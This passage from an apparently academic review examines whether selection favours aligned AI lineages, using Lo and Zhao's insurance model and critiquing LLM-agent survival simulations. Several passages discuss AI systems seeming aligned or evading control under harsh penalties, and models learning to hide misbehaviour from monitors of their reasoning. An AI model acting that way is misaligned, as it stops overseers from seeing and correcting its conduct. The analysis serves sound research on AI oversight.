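In an ordinary generation, aligned instances leave fewer successors because of the cost. But with probability $q$ there is a shock, such as a fault in software that every instance of a lineage shares. After a shock, an instance has successors only if it is restored. People restore an aligned instance with probability $\tau$, their targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability $1-\tau$. At 50% accuracy, they favour neither kind. A lineage can also restore itself, and $h$ is its capacity to do so as a fraction of the human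 capacity.

A lineage in which some instances help people grows more slowly in good times but recovers better from shocks. Help for humans is a kind of insurance, much as nesting on the ridge was for the animals that couldn't predict the weather. Lo and Zhao prove that the lineage that grows fastest in the long run chooses the aligned behaviour with probability

$$f^*=\frac{q}{c}-\frac{(1-q)(1-\tau+h)}{2\tau-1}$$

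for accuracies above 50%. If the formula gives a negative number, the best probability is zero, and if it gives a number above 1, the best probability is 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is larger when self-directed instances also get help from people, or when the lineage can manage without it.

Suppose shocks occur in 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of an instance's resources. The formula gives these results.

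| Targeting accuracy | Aligned share if the lineage can't restore itself | Aligned share if $h$ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0% | 10.2% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

So selection favours no alignment at all unless accuracy exceeds a threshold, which is

$$\tau_{\min}=\frac{(1-q)c(1+h)+q}{(1-q)c+2q}$$

In the example, the required accuracy is about 85.5% when the lineage can't restore itself and 92.6% when $h$ is 0.1. If $h$ is above about 0.2, even perfect accuracy isn't enough. AI systems' dependence on people doesn't matter if people help the self-directed systems almost as often as the aligned ones. It also isn't enough for aligned systems to make humanity richer and better able to support AI, because every lineage shares that benefit while only the aligned ones give something up to provide it.

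These figures assume that people help only after shocks. They could also reward AI systems in ordinary times. If the reward is a fraction $B$ of what an instance normally produces, selection favours complete alignment when

$$(2\tau-1)B\ge c$$

A reward of 20% is enough when accuracy is 75% and the cost is 10%. Restoration alone would favour no alignment at that accuracy, so regular rewards could be much more effective than selective rescue.

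The conditions that favour alignment may not last. A lineage can invest in its own means of recovery, which is the closest the model comes to stockpiling resources. If a unit of investment restores more instances than a unit spent on helping people, the fastest-growing lineage switches entirely to investment. A growing AI population can have a similar effect, because each instance gets less help if people's total capacity to restore AI systems is fixed. If AI can keep growing without help, alignment eventually disappears permanently.

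People may also stop distinguishing between the two kinds of system. Evaluating AI takes effort, and everyone may benefit from better AI behaviour whether or not they helped evaluate it. In the model, people who don't evaluate AI systems can therefore do better than those who do. As fewer people evaluate them, accuracy falls, and once it drops below the threshold, the benefit disappears too.

Strict controls on AI may not work if evaluation is imperfect, because heavy penalties can give a system more reason to seem aligned or evade control than to change its behaviour. Lo and Zhao find that genuine compliance is favoured only if penalties are strong enough to discourage self-directed behaviour but not so strong that seeming aligned or evading control becomes the better option.

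The model supports Boudry and Friederich's view that selection by people can favour helpful AI systems, but it shows that the conditions for this can be demanding. It is limited as evidence about resource acquisition because a self-directed instance keeps its resources for replication, which isn't the same as seeking more of them, and an aligned one could acquire a great deal and use a tenth of it to help people. Lo and Zhao also assume the costs and probabilities rather than estimating them from data, and they assume that the instances of a lineage choose independently. If all the instances acted together, mixing the two behaviours would no longer protect the lineage against shocks.

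Whether selection favours some alignment in most versions of the model depends on how we count the versions. In the example without rewards or self-restoration, with accuracy ranging from 50% to 99.9%, selection favours alignment in about 29% of the range if we divide it into equal steps of accuracy. If we use a logarithmic scale for the error rate, so that each halving of the errors counts as one step, the figure is about 80%. To know which side of the threshold we are on, we would have to measure how accurately people reward and restore AI systems.

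### Experiments that vary the environment

When AI agents change their behaviour in an experiment, the change isn't always a result of selection. The agents may be responding to a new situation, as people do when food becomes scarce. Selection requires that some agents leave more successors than others, and that the successors inherit the behaviour.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied the harshness of a simulated world. The title refers to a finding in psychology that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents moved around a grid of 81 squares, where they could gather food, trade, rest, train or attack one another. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose every agent's actions without advice on strategy. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food per turn, called upkeep, and died when it ran out. Every run had the same supply of food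 and trading tokens and lasted at most 60 turns.

| Upkeep per turn | Trades | Attacks | Agents left at the end | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under moderate pressure, because trades rose to 29 at an upkeep of 5 and then fell. But much of that fall came from the harshest run lasting only 20 turns. Agents in that run made 0.40 trades per turn, compared with 0.48 at an upkeep of 5 and about 0.2 at an upkeep of 2. The number of attacks also fell, partly because agents died before they could make them.

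In another run, upkeep was low and agents could reproduce. Eight of them could propose reproduction and the other eight could accept or refuse. Over 40 turns, the agents never attacked each other, and they tried to reproduce 17 times and had three offspring. Pasichnyk attributes the lack of attacks to agents competing for mates instead of survival. That may be right, but this run also used a smaller grid and let agents send messages, so it doesn't isolate the cause.

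Neither version shows selection changing the agents' strategies. In the survival runs, no agents reproduced. In the other run, the offspring inherited attributes such as strength and speed, but the same language model made decisions for both parents and offspring, and three births are too few to show a trend. Most settings had only one run. Pasichnyk counted trades, attacks and survivors, but did not measure how strongly agents tended to accumulate food or tokens beyond their needs.

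In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment with prompts, which did involve selection, the payment rule determined whether accuracy rose or fell. Vallinder and Hughes's donation game also involved selection, and cooperation rose among agents based on one model but fell among those based on another. The same rules can therefore lead to different results, depending on the initial systems and the variants they produce.

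Training can also change behaviour in ways that developers didn't intend. Lo and Zhao cite work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. This is evidence about training, since no population of agents competed to leave successors. It still supports the worry that breeders who judge only what they can see will get agents that conceal their misbehaviour.

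The Darwin Gödel Machine combines selection with revision, but its tests measure coding ability. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, an agent's wealth measured only its success at the task, not a separate disposition to acquire more. A direct test would give agents a chance to take resources their tasks don't require, record which ones do, and let buyers or an automatic rule decide which agents to copy. Repeating the test with different copying rules, and with random copying as a control, would show which rules make acquisitive agents more or less common.
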